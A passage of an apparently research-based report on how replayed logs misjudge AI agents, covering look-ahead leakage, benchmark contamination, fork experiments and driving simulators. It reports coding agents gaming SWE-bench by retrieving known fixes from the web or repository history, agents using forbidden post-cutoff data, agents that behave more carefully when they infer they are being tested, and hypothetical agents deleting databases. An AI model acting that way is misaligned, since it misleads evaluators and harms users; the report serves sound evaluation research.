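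They had no access to the funds' actual positions and call their explanation tentative. A follow-up, Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), supports this explanation with transaction data. A simulated high-frequency strategy lost heavily in the week of 6 August but made money before and after, which fits a wave of forced selling better than a strategy that had stopped working. But the follow-up also found that losses on portfolios built from measures of company value began in July and lasted until the end of the year.

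Economists call a more general form of this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a central bank raises inflation to exploit this, workers will come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, and the benefit may vanish.

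An agent's users can undo a safety improvement in the same way. Suppose the software company's old agent attempts a harmful deletion in one task in 1,000, and the company's engineers catch 95% of these attempts because they don't trust it. Harm then occurs in one task in 20,000. The new agent makes half as many attempts, but the engineers trust it more and catch only 60% of them, so harm occurs in one task in 5,000. That is four times as often as before, even though a replay would correctly show that the new agent attempts half as many harmful deletions.

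When users delegate more to a better model, the tasks it gets also change. They may let it run for 200 steps when its predecessor stopped after 20. If each step carries the same small risk, each run is about ten times as risky. The later steps may also be more dangerous, and OpenAI found new kinds of failure in its long-running model. Attackers respond to the release too. They have more to gain from an agent with access to payments than from one that only answers questions, so the share of attacks in old logs doesn't indicate how many the new agent will face. And if many companies use the same model, a message that tricks one agent may trick them all in the same week, much as one fund's sale hurt every fund with a similar portfolio.

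Other shifts don't depend on how people respond to the agent. A supplier may change a tool's output, or the company may connect the agent to a new payment service. Ordinary chat traffic also drifts as users take up new topics. The company can often prepare for such changes before release by rebuilding the new tool in a test environment. It can't prepare this way for changes in trust or in attackers' interest, because those begin only once people use the agent.

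### What finance does about it

Banks can give more weight to past periods of stress. For example, the current Basel rule lets a bank scale up the volatility in its data to reflect a recent stress period, after notifying its supervisor. The software company could similarly replay more tasks from days with outages, migrations or attacks. It would then have to weight the results by how common such days are, or it would overstate the ordinary rate of harm. A more serious drawback is that replaying past crises may not prepare a company for a new one. For the stock-trading funds, August 1998 was no guide to August 2007.

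Scenario tests go further by inventing a crisis. After its losses, UBS placed less emphasis on VaR and more on scenarios in which a shock in one market spreads to others. An agent's developer could similarly write a scenario in which a tool returns corrupted data, the agent has unusually wide permissions and nobody answers its questions. Such tests can expose a weakness that doesn't appear in any log, but they don't show how likely the scenario is, so they can't alone support a claim about how often failures occur. They also depend on the imagination of whoever writes them. UBS warned that real events could be worse than its scenarios, and that comparing banks' stress results can be highly misleading because each bank chooses its own scenarios.

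A shorter history makes a limit react faster. With 1,250 days of data, about 13 days of crisis-sized losses must occur before the 99% limit fully reflects them. With 250 days, it takes about three. But a limit that depends on the three or so largest losses is unreliable, and the crisis drops out of the data after a year. Similarly, an agent developer who replays only last month's logs gets tasks that resemble current use but loses most of the rare failures.

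The last remedy is to monitor live results for changes and update the model. In its first-quarter report, UBS (2009) credits a better model and newer data that included the turmoil for the drop from 25 breaches to two. The update seems to have worked, but it came after 79 breaches in two years. If the daily breach rate rises from 1% to 2%, an alarm that goes off after five breaches takes 250 days on average to do so. For an agent that destroys a database once in 5,000 tasks, the same alarm would go off after about 25,000 tasks and five lost databases.

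A company can get an earlier warning by monitoring how the agent is used as well as the harm it causes. It can record how long runs last, which tools the agent calls, what permissions it has, and how often engineers approve a command within a second or two. If the average run has grown from 20 steps to 60 since the replay, the company knows that its test no longer matches current use, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Many changes in use are harmless, so this monitoring also produces false alarms, and each one requires a new replay or a period with tighter permissions.

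## Tests for future information leaking into a replay

A replay can also mislead when the agent has information from after the replayed moment. Corrections for the number of trials don't catch this look-ahead bias, as Gencay showed by planting a leak.

### How the future gets in

A language model's training text may describe the period being replayed. Older backtests of simple rules, such as comparing two moving averages, did not have this problem. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff (the date at which its training text ends), the correlation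 was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero.

Search and retrieval can leak future information even when every document has a date. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar day, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a stock for a day after a headline reports good results or a raised forecast, and bet against it after bad ones. With headlines matched by day and trades at the closing price, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. The software company would have the same problem if its candidate could search the internal wiki while replaying a task from March, because the search might return a page an engineer wrote in April about what went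 wrong.

Historical data also changes after the event. Companies restate their accounts, and a database that keeps only the latest version supplies figures that investors didn't see until months later. Choosing test cases by which ones survived also leaks future information. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest US companies. A portfolio holding equal amounts of their shares returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list consists of companies that stayed large. A company that kept logs only of runs that finished would introduce the same bias into its replays.

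A rebuilt environment may contain material from after the replay date, such as a newer version of a tool, a cached file, or a record of later code changes.

Agents also make these mistakes when they build a backtest. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents had to find data on the web and backtest a strategy for a simulated investor, using only data up to a set date. In 25 of 120 sessions, the agent delivered the strategy that the investor wanted. Ten of those 25 used data from after the set date, and one more had look-ahead in the backtest itself. Every session that the simulated investor approved failed at least one check by a program. A developer who asks an agent to build a replay should therefore check the dates with a separate program.

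### A definition that a program can check

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, takes a definition from computer security. A program has the property of non-interference if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. Fonseca treats the future as the secret. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two versions of all the data that a replay can reach, and write $I \approx_t I'$ if they agree on everything that was available by time $t$. If $d_t(I)$ is the decision the system makes at time $t$, the replay is free of look-ahead when, for every $t$,

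$$I \approx_t I' \implies d_t(I) = d_t(I')$$

In words, changing data that became available only after $t$ must not change a decision made at $t$.

The relevant date is when the information became available, which may be later than the date it describes. An engineer's report on a March outage was not available in March if the engineer finished it in April. A tool imitator like the one Williams and colleagues built can leak later information because it works from the whole original run. Suppose the candidate opens a file at step 5, and the logging agent first opened that file at step 30. The imitator can safely return the logged contents if the file already had those contents at step 5, but not if the logging agent wrote them at step 20.

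The definition suggests scrambling everything after $t$, running the system again and checking whether its decision changes. A change reveals a leak, but the absence of a change proves little, since the leak may affect a different decision or need different data to show up. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every possible replay as free of look-ahead if the values in the data can determine when other data becomes available. Certification is possible when a fixed schedule determines availability, and Fonseca built a checker for this case. It caught all 33 leaks that Fonseca planted, 18 of which the scrambling test missed, but it also rejected 15 of 20 clean cases. Fonseca designed the cases to be difficult, so these are not error rates for ordinary backtests.

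Language models complicate the scrambling test because the same model may decide differently on identical data. Wang avoids this problem by comparing what the agent saw instead of what it decided. The check feeds the agent's recorded replies into copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. Everything the agent saw up to that day must match the original run exactly.

Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 runs. The check caught 36 of the 48 leaks when the chosen days were at fixed points in each period. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in the 2026 period none of the chosen days was a decision day, so the check missed every leak that lasted a single day. After Wang moved the chosen days to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to scramble future information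 at the moments when the agent searches or opens a file.

None of these checks covers what the model learned in training. Scrambling the stored news doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the weights encode the fact that a stock fell, the model can use it in both runs and make the same decision, so the replay passes. Applying the definition in full would require training a second model on an altered history, which would be far too expensive. Inspecting the code also misses this kind of leak, because the code may supply only old data to a model trained on later events. Fonseca acknowledges that the checker cannot inspect weights.

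### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

Researchers therefore have to look for signs of memory in how agents behave. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared half a year in 2021 with half a year in 2024, choosing periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). In the later period, all five systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. The systems still earned 28% to 50% of their earlier returns, although Li and colleagues describe the result as a collapse to a "statistical zero".

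The fall alone doesn't prove that memory was responsible, because two periods with the same market return can differ in which stocks rose and how easy they were to pick. Li and colleagues therefore altered the inputs as well, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some of those may have been reasonable, since a good forecast needn't depend on every input, but more would probably have changed if the agents were analysing the data. In a third test, GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023. Their average score was at least 85% in each category, so they had knowledge of the period that they could have used in their predictions.

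Wang's benchmark is designed to block the channels through which future information leaks and to measure what the agents can still earn. Six models from four companies traded the 56 stocks through the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022 and the rise of 2026. They saw each headline only after it was published, and traded each period both with real names and "blind", with names and dates hidden. Wang then calculated alpha, this time accounting for company size, growth stocks and recent winners as well as the overall market.

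None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because its alpha would have had to be about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha across all runs, which is stronger evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents' stock picks probably added nothing.

When the same model was run twice over the same period with only the random seed changed, the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models differed by only 8.7 points. A comparison of returns before and after a cutoff therefore needs several runs on each side, or it may mostly measure noise.

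Memory didn't make these agents better traders. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 2022 well, but being given the real names did not improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs, the named run returned 1.3 points more than the blind one, but it also took more market risk, and named runs did not produce significant alphas more often. These results are hard to reconcile with the large falls in *Profit Mirage*. One possible reason is that *Profit Mirage* measured returns and Sharpe ratios, which include the effect of market exposure, while Wang's alpha removes it.

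The kind of decision also seems to matter. A companion study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), tested agents before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 sharp falls on bad news. No agent beat simple rules such as buying before every announcement. Given only a stock's ticker and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction of 59.2% of the reactions before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. The drop is uncertain because at most 169 of the announcements came after the cutoff, so its standard error is at least 4.5 points. The 59.2% is more convincing evidence of memorization, because the model had almost nothing else to go on. When shown the company's name, an agent based on Google's Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% after it.

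The agents also estimated the chance that a stock would drop by 5% or more, which is closer to a safety question. In random pairs where only one announcement was followed by such a drop, ranking by recent volatility identified that announcement as the riskier one 62% of the time. No blind agent did better than 61%, but agents that saw the company's name scored as high as 67%. Without the blind runs, a reader might have concluded that the agents were good at predicting large drops.

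A model can probably recall an earnings announcement more usefully than a stock's drift over an ordinary week, because the announcement has a name, a date and a known outcome. A widely reported AI incident also has these features.

Most published studies don't give readers enough information to judge whether memory affected the results. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Memory was relevant to 16, and 11 of those reported nothing about it. None of the 16 documented a training cutoff or another control for every model and period it tested. The trading system FinCon was tested only on stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, a condition that nobody could have checked in advance. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand and graded only their reporting, so the review doesn't show how many of the results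 are wrong.

### What the remedies can do

The cleanest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, but this leaves little data. Wang's earnings study had only 75 announcements that came after every model's cutoff, so a model would have to predict more than 62.7% of them correctly to do significantly better than chance. The test also covers only the conditions of those few months, and it depends on the vendor reporting the cutoff accurately. The next model may need a new set of events, because its training text may include these.

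Leakage is less of a risk for the software company than for traders, because its logs are private and the candidate can't have read them unless the vendor trains on customers' data. An AI developer that replays its own users' conversations should check whether the candidate was trained on them.

Another option is to use a model trained only on text from before the replayed date. Xu and colleagues consider this a workable alternative where the dates of the text are reliable. It could help an economist who wants to know whether the news of 2015 predicted prices. It is much less useful for a safety test, because the company needs to know how the model it plans to release behaves, and a model with different training may behave differently.

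Hiding names and dates keeps the candidate itself in the test, and it can remove explicit identifiers. Wang scanned 4,830 blind prompts and found no ticker, company name, year or date. But a model may still recognise an episode such as early 2020 from a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days. Hiding names can also change the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to memory. In 38 of Wang's 43 pairs, the agent took more market risk when it saw real names. If the software company replaces the name of its production database with "database A", it may remove the clue that would have made the candidate careful.

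Telling the model to ignore what it learned about later events is the weakest of these remedies. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing the limits of such instructions, and note that a model can fail to recall an event when asked even though its weights contain information about it. So neither a model's agreement to ignore later events nor its failure to recall them is good evidence that it isn't using that information.

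Li and colleagues instead try to make the model's memory of past outcomes less useful. Their system has the model write a trading strategy as code, then tests the code on altered histories in which the remembered outcome no longer holds. They report a Sharpe ratio on later data 1.4 times that of the best rival system. A developer can't replace a coding agent with a fixed rule, because the agent has to make decisions as it works, but can still alter the history it is tested on.

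Wang recommends combining several of these methods: playing each period with and without names, splitting the scores at the cutoff, and asking the model what it remembers. The results may disagree, as they did for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose recall of 2022 did not improve its scores.

### Old bugs with known fixes

In software, the best-known replay is SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives coding agents real bugs from public repositories. One version, SWE-bench Verified, uses 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the developers merged their fix. It then writes its own fix, which automated tests check.

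The choice of tasks uses some information from the future, because the benchmark includes only bugs whose fixes developers later merged along with changes to the project's tests. It leaves out bugs that nobody managed to fix, so an agent's success rate on it may be higher than on a list of open bugs.

Since the projects are public, a model may also have read the fixes in training. Researchers have tested for this by giving models only a bug report and asking which file needed changing. Accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower on repositories in other languages, such as C#, than on the benchmark's Python projects. This is consistent with models having memorised the benchmark's projects, although they may just know Python projects better in general.

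In 2025, users found a more direct leak. The environments still contained commits (saved changes to the code) from after the replayed date, and some agents searched this history and found the real fix. Members of the benchmark's team said that their code for hiding later commits was inadequate, but that only recent models had exploited the gap, in a small fraction of runs. Critics replied that the team had no automatic way to check past runs, so nobody knew how many were affected. The team has since removed the later commits.

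Later models used such leaks much more. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the repository's history. The benchmark team had already repaired some of the history leak, but Cursor was using environments from before the repair.

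Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Scores fell for most of the models it reran:

| Model | Benchmark | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
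| GPT-5.5, highest effort listed | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The 63% overstates the leak's effect on the score. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on SWE-bench Pro, but its score fell by only 14 without internet access, so it could apparently solve most of those bugs without looking up the answer. Even the 14 points may overstate the effect, because an agent without internet access also loses ordinary documentation. Jain adds that the gap depends on the instructions. For example, telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

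The leak distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts any single score. On the multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points with normal access but by only 6 with restricted access. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with normal access and lower with restricted access. The newer Opus model gained more from the leak because it was better at finding the answers, so a developer who compares a candidate with its predecessor can't assume that a flaw in the replay affects both equally.

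### What a leak does to a safety test

Look-ahead usually makes a trading agent seem more profitable, but it can make any agent seem safer or more dangerous. In one of Wang's experiments, agents saw the evening's headlines too early. Their returns didn't improve, and in 17 of 18 pairs their worst five-day loss was larger than the matching run's.

For a coding agent, the more worrying possibility is that a leak hides dangerous behaviour. An agent that finds the fix online may finish in five steps. In live use the fix would not exist yet, so the same agent might work for 60 steps, run into errors and start deleting files to get past them. Suppose the agent would break a rule in 2% of live tasks, always late in a long run. If it can look up the answer to half of the replayed tasks, the replay would show a rate of about 1%.

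Blocking the internet stops the agent from finding later information online, but it can hide other dangers. An agent that can't reach outside services can't send them confidential data, so the replay can't show whether it would. A better replay would offer the web, the wiki and the code history as they stood at the replayed moment, though building these copies takes a lot of work and some old pages no longer exist. Where this is impossible, the company should at least read a sample of successful runs to see how the agent succeeded.

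Memory causes a different problem when a developer replays a famous accident. A candidate trained on accounts of the PocketOS deletion may recognise the situation and refuse to delete anything. That would be an improvement in that one situation, but it may not carry over to a different company, tool or kind of data.

The closest experimental evidence comes from trading. Li and colleagues trained two small models on data from 2020 to 2022 for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. On a test period within those years, one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data the models hadn't seen, their accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to its earlier level. Training on the answers therefore improved the replay scores but made the models less accurate on unseen data. Training on accounts of accidents may be more useful, because they usually explain what went wrong,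 while past prices teach very little about future ones.

The company can check whether the candidate is recognising the accident by changing the details. It could replace the database with a set of customer emails, use a different cloud provider, or have the dangerous permission come from a different source. If the candidate avoids the harm in 19 of 20 replays of the original accident but only 12 of 20 variants, much of its good behaviour probably comes from recognising the original. The company should also include a version in which the deletion is safe and the user has clearly asked for it. A candidate that still refuses may be reacting only to the resemblance to the original accident.

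An old date can also reveal that the situation is a test. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using a tool already installed in the environment. The installed version was too new to have the bug. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it, which pushed it towards searching for the fix. A candidate might similarly notice that the files are two years old, that a service it knows has closed is still running, or that the system clock disagrees with the logs. It may then act more recklessly than it would in live use because it concludes that nobody will be harmed, or more carefully because it concludes that someone is grading it. In the second case, the replay will make it look safer than it is.

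Moving every date forward by the same amount would remove the simplest clue to the replay's period, but software versions and news would still reveal it. Replaying last week's logs avoids most of these clues, and the model's training data is less likely to cover what happened next, but a week of logs contains few rare failures.

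## Experiments that compare replayed runs with live ones

Even without leaks, a replay becomes inaccurate once the candidate does something the logging agent didn't. The size of the error depends on how early the two agents' actions diverge. Researchers can measure this error by stopping an agent partway through a task, having another agent finish it in the live environment, and comparing the result with the record.

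### Changing the model partway through a run

Gonuguntla ran this experiment to check a method developers often use to test routers, programs that switch between a cheap model and a stronger one during a task to save money. The method scores routers on logs, which assumes that the rest of the logged run would still have happened after a switch. The experiment used bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters.

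In the base run, one model works on a task until it finishes or reaches 50 steps. Gonuguntla then forks the run at 30% and 70% of its length, rebuilding the environment each time by re-executing the logged commands. From each fork, the other model continues to the end in the swap arm, while the original model does so in the control arm.

Gonuguntla did this for six sets of 30 tasks, half switching to the larger model and half to the smaller, which gave 717 forked runs. The main measure is the number of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the new run's remaining commands into the base run's, divided by the length of the longer list. A second measure is the share of the base run's remaining commands that came before the first difference. Up to that point, a replay would have shown the new model the correct state.

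| Switch | Fork point | Commands changed: swap | Commands changed: control | States still valid: swap | States still valid: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 94% | 67% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% | 49% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 90% | 23% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% | 16% | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of cases when switching up and 77% when switching down, compared with 35% and 6% in the control arms.

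These measures are somewhat strict. Two commands count as different unless their text matches exactly, so two ways of listing the same directory count as a departure, and every state after the first departure is treated as invalid. Matching commands by what they do would keep a replay valid for longer, though probably not much longer when nine in ten commands change.

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the result of a switch. The prediction was the new model's result when it attempted the same task alone from the start. It was right in 351 of 356 cases, but only because nearly every run failed. Predicting failure every time would have been right in 353. Using the logs missed all three actual successes and predicted two that didn't happen.

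Rare harms create the same problem. If an agent does harm in one run in 1,000, a replay that never shows harm still matches the live runs 99.9% of the time. A developer who checks a replay against live runs should therefore report the replay's accuracy on the runs where harm occurred.

Five cases are very few, and both models were weak, solving between 0% and 3% of the tasks in their base runs. Stronger models might agree more often on the sensible next step. There is also little evidence that a switch changes the final result. The result changed in five forked runs, all in swap arms, but those runs came from only three tasks. If such changes were equally likely in both arms, and forks of the same task tended to change together, the changes for all three tasks would fall in swap arms one time in eight. The evidence that the commands diverge almost at once is much stronger, because they did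 so in all six sets of runs. The experiment did not measure harmful actions.

### Running the unchanged agent again

Both models ran at temperature zero, meaning they always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of one), so two runs from the same point should be identical. The large model came close, with half of its control runs never departing from the base run, but the small model's control runs departed 90% to 96% of the time. One likely reason is that servers process requests in batches, and small rounding differences can depend on which requests share a batch. These differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and every later step builds on that choice.

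The two models also had different compressed weight formats, FP8 and AWQ. Because each format was used with only one model, Gonuguntla can't say how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the model. A developer therefore has to measure repeatability on the setup it uses.

The first command changed about three quarters of the time after either early switch, so the two would look almost the same without the control arms. After subtracting the control rates, the switch itself accounts for 39 percentage points when switching up and 71 when switching down. The controls also weaken the paper's suggestion that late switches disturb a run less than early ones. The suggestion holds for switching down, where the share of commands changed in excess of the control fell from 66 points for early switches to 45 for late ones. For switching up, it fell only from 27 to 25, so most of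 the apparent benefit of switching late was lower noise.

A control arm can also reveal faults in the replay. Suppose the software company's logging agent broke a rule in 200 of 10,000 live tasks, and that when the logging agent and the candidate each replay all 10,000, both break a rule in 120. The candidate is then probably no safer than the logging agent, and the replay is missing 40% of the violations, perhaps because the rebuilt environment lacks the services where they happened. Without the control arm, the drop from 200 to 120 would look like a large improvement.

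### Rebuilding the environment

All of this depends on the container being in the right state when the new model takes over. Gonuguntla re-executed 11,702 commands, and all but one gave the recorded return code, which indicates whether a command succeeded. Comparing return codes is a loose check, because a command can succeed both times but print different output.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used a stricter check on the same benchmark. They compared each command's full printed output, after masking details such as timestamps and memory addresses, as well as the list of changed files. Only 70 of 94 runs (74%) matched throughout. Of the 24 that didn't, 22 first differed in the printed output and only one in the return code, so checking return codes alone would have missed most of them. Many of the mismatches may be harmless,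 since the files themselves usually matched.

Shen and colleagues dropped every run that didn't match, because they would have been measuring a different history if they had continued from a different state. But the dropped runs weren't a random sample. The mismatches came mostly from commands that ran tests or Python scripts, wrote files, or set aside changes in version control, and from output such as random tokens. Runs that reached the 100-step limit matched 90% of the time, while medium-length runs that ended with a submitted fix matched only 60% of the time.

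The researchers replaced dropped runs with others of similar length and ending, which helps keep the mix of run types steady. But the replacements had to pass the same check that the dropped runs failed, so runs whose commands give varying output are still underrepresented within each type.

This selection is more worrying in a safety test. Output tends to vary when a command depends on timing, random identifiers, other processes or outside services, and an agent that uses live services can do more lasting damage than one working on local files. Suppose 74% of the company's runs can be replayed, and the agent breaks a rule in 1% of those and 4% of the rest. The true rate is 1.8%, but the rate in the replayed runs is only 1%. The containers in Shen and colleagues' study had no network connection, so a company whose agent calls outside services might have to drop more than a quarter of its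 runs.

The company can check for this bias because it also has the logging agent's records of the dropped runs. If the logging agent broke rules more often in those runs, the remaining sample underrepresents runs with violations. A replay report should therefore give the share of runs dropped and the logged violation rate among them.

Many logs don't include a copy of the files the agent started with. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built 129 test tasks from recorded sessions of people using coding agents, and tried to reconstruct the starting files where a task needed them. Their system restores what the logged agent read, undoes the changes it made, and has a model write plausible contents for whatever is missing. It then replays the logged tool calls, and another model scores how well each result agrees with the recorded one, from 0 to 1. When a call scores badly, agents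 repair the environment and try again, usually for up to three rounds.

In a trial on 100 sessions, 57 needed files. Human reviewers could assess 46 of the rebuilt workspaces and accepted 38 of them (82.6%). If the 11 they could not assess count as failures, the acceptance rate is 67% of all 57. In a separate trial, 132 software environments had a mean replay score of 0.9175, up from 0.82 before repairs, and 90% of them scored at least 0.8.

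The 0.9175 is an in-sample score because it covers the same logged calls that the agents used to repair each environment. A candidate that opens a file the logging agent never opened may get contents that a model made up, and the score doesn't measure how good those are. Holding back some logged calls from the repairs and scoring only those would be a fairer test. The average can also hide a serious failure. If 46 of 50 calls match perfectly and four fail completely, the score is 0.92, even if one of the four was meant to list the backups that the agent is about to delete.

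Shi and colleagues also left out tasks that needed private inputs they couldn't recover, or remote systems and password-protected services they couldn't reproduce. These exclusions are reasonable for a benchmark of coding skill, but for the software company they would remove most of the tasks in which an agent could reach the production database.

### Choosing where to fork

A replay that starts partway through a run also keeps any mistake the logging agent had already made. Shen and colleagues measured where failed runs went wrong by restarting the agent from many points in each one. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, the value of that prefix is

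$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

for the same agent with its remaining steps. They estimated this by counting successes among repeated continuations, using about 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs. A sharp fall in $V$ between two steps means that the agent lost much of its chance of success there.

The largest fall in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, often when the agent had only read a file and settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. The task became almost certain to fail a median of six steps later. Judge models that read the transcripts rarely found these moments. At 64 of the 95 steps they had marked as the first mistake, the chance of success didn't fall at all. However, the measurement is also uncertain, and in simulations the full procedure picked exactly the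 right step only 28% of the time.

A developer who forks a run just before a visibly bad action may give the candidate a prefix in which the damage is already likely. Forking one step before a deletion shows whether the candidate would go through with it, but not whether the candidate would have got into that position. An earlier fork tests more of the candidate's own behaviour. The evidence for this comes from failed bug fixes, however, and a harmful deletion may depend more on a single step.

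Detecting a rare harm also takes many continuations. If a prefix leads to a deletion 1% of the time, the company needs about 300 continuations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

Shen and colleagues also checked a forecast against new runs. For each of 30 failed runs, they chose a point at which restarting the task from scratch looked better than continuing. Based on earlier runs of the same tasks, the forecast was that 45% of restarts would succeed. When the agent made 240 restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing. The shortfall from the forecast could be chance, but selection probably contributed, because a task was more likely to qualify if its earlier runs had been lucky. In the 13 cases where the chosen point was the start of the run, the new runs did worse than forecast nine times and never did better.

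### Open-loop and closed-loop driving

Self-driving researchers have compared replayed and interactive tests for longer. In open-loop tests, the system sees a recorded scene and plans a path for the next few seconds but never drives it. In closed-loop tests, it drives the whole route.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for driving systems that had taken both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Smaller distances are better, so a perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with the closed-loop score. They report a correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) across seven systems, but the results they list for those systems give about −0.14. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, though seven systems are too few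 to reliably detect a moderate correlation.

A newer open-loop score judges whether the planned path would be safe and make progress:

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5E}{12}$$

where $N$ measures the absence of collisions for which the car is at fault, $D$ whether it stays on the drivable area, $T$ its margin before a possible collision, $C$ comfort and $E$ progress along the route. For eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving.

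The improvement makes sense because there are many good ways to drive through a scene, and a metric based on distance from the recording penalises all but the recorded one. Agents can also do a task well in many ways, so a grader that judges whether the candidate's command is dangerous should predict live behaviour better than a count of how often the command differs from the logged one.

But the 0.90 correlation does not show that open-loop tests predict crashes. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision score alone, compared with 0.83 for progress alone. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, so there was little variation to correlate. A company comparing agents that all avoid violations in about 99% of replayed tasks would have the same problem.

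SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and safety margin. It ranked third of the eight systems on the open-loop score but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower closed-loop rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say the scoring rules for these eight results count slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

Wang and colleagues suggest two more general reasons why the tests disagree, though they did not test either one. First, small errors add up. Driving slightly too slowly hardly matters during the four seconds of the open-loop test, but over a whole route it can mean missing a green light and falling further behind. Second, recorded traffic doesn't react. A car that cuts in sharply looks safe if the driver behind carries on as recorded, but a real driver might brake or swerve. They also cite work from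 Waymo in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different designs. If the same is true of AI agents, replay may be more reliable for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing models from different developers.

The closed-loop runs in this comparison took place in the simulator CARLA, so the 0.90 measures agreement between a replay and a simulation. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveE2E* that researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulators because testing on roads is expensive.

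The choice of simulator can change which driving system scores higher. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same systems with two kinds of simulated traffic, one following simple rules and the other controlled by a model trained on real driving. The path that a human driver had taken scored 76 out of 100 with the rule-based traffic and 94 with the learned traffic. Part of that gain may have arisen because only the vehicles most relevant to the tested car reacted in the learned version, while the rest followed the recording. On a set of difficult scenes, a rule-based planner beat a learned one 75 to 69 in the rule-based traffic but lost 67 to 76 in the learned traffic.

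A test described as "closed-loop" can still include parts that don't react to the system being tested. In the closed-loop benchmark DriveE2E, the tested car sees the results of its own movements, but all other traffic follows its recorded path whatever the car does. Yu and colleagues chose this design because simulating many reacting vehicles would be too slow, and because existing models of other drivers can behave erratically at busy junctions. A rebuilt coding environment is similarly limited, since the files respond to the agent but its human colleagues don't. Developers who call a replay closed-loop should therefore state which parts of it can react to the agent.

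### How many steps a replay stays valid

Resampling a response is valid for one step, whichever model writes it, because everything before that step really happened. But it only tests situations that the logging agent reached, and the candidate may never reach them or may reach worse ones. Gonuguntla adds that a new model picks up some of the old model's style from the messages it inherits, so even that one response may differ from what it would write in its own run.

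Recorded tool outputs soon stop being usable because the candidate's commands depart from the recorded ones. After the early switches, only about a quarter of the runs were still on the recorded path by the second command. After the late switches, the runs that departed did so after about four matching commands on average. If a candidate needs 50 steps to finish a task, four matching commands are too few to learn much about what it would do after an error.

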